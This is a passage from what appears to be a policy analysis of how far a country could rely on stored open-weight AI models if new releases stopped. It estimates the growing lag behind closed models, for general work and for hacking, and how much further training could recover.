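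The ministry also needs to save the software that runs the model and have enough working accelerators. Under a chip embargo, the country would keep the weights but could run fewer and fewer copies of the model as its machines broke down.

A halt in open-model releases would affect many national programmes. Consensus Drift reports that 40 of the 50 government-backed model projects in CNAS's April index disclose how they were built. Nineteen started from an existing open model, 17 started from scratch, and four did both. So 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on weights published by others.

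### How a stored model ages

A stored model does not get worse, but its lag grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, so if nobody published a better open model, it would be 429 days (about 14 months) behind on November 4, 2027.

That would be more a return to earlier conditions than a collapse. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open models lagged closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

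If Chinese companies alone stopped publishing open models, the loss would be smaller. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 175 days behind closed models at its release. Closed models reached K3.1 Pro's level on September 1, 2026, so an American open model with the same lag as Ergo would match it around February 23, 2027. From then on, users could switch to American releases about six months behind closed models, whereas K3.1 Pro was two months behind at its release. This assumes that Amazon or another American developer keeps publishing at the same pace, though none of them is required to.

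The lag matters more for hacking than for general work. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every D months. A model that was L months behind at release and has been kept for t months can handle tasks 2^(−(L + t)/D) times as long as the leader can. For general work, the table assumes K3.1 Pro's lag at release of 2.1 months and METR's doubling time of seven months. For hacking, it assumes a lag of 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch AI's estimate for the best open model, and the AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months.

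| Time since release | Task length relative to the leader, general work | Task length relative to the leader, hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 38% |
| 6 months | 45% | 16% |
| 1 year | 25% | 7% |
| 2 years | 8% | 1% |

These figures are rough, and the ones for general work may be too favourable, because open models have trailed by eight to ten months on private benchmarks. If a stored model started nine months behind the leader, after a year it would manage tasks only about 13 per cent as long as the leader's, instead of 25 per cent.

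In a contest such as breaking into a defended network, this decline could make a stored model useless against a well-equipped opponent within a year or two, though it might stay dangerous for much longer against an opponent that never updates its software.

A model's age hardly matters for tasks with a performance ceiling, such as sorting messages. An old model's training data would not include later events or new slang, but its users could supply recent documents with each request or train it a little further.

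Further training can also make up some of the lost ground. DeepSeek used only 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1, which is far better at reasoning. If country B's 200 accelerators matched DeepSeek's H800s, they could do that much training in 31 days. But country B would also need enough good training examples and researchers who could repeat DeepSeek's work on a newer model. It could generate some of the examples by paying to use a closed model, if the model's developer and the developer's government allowed it.
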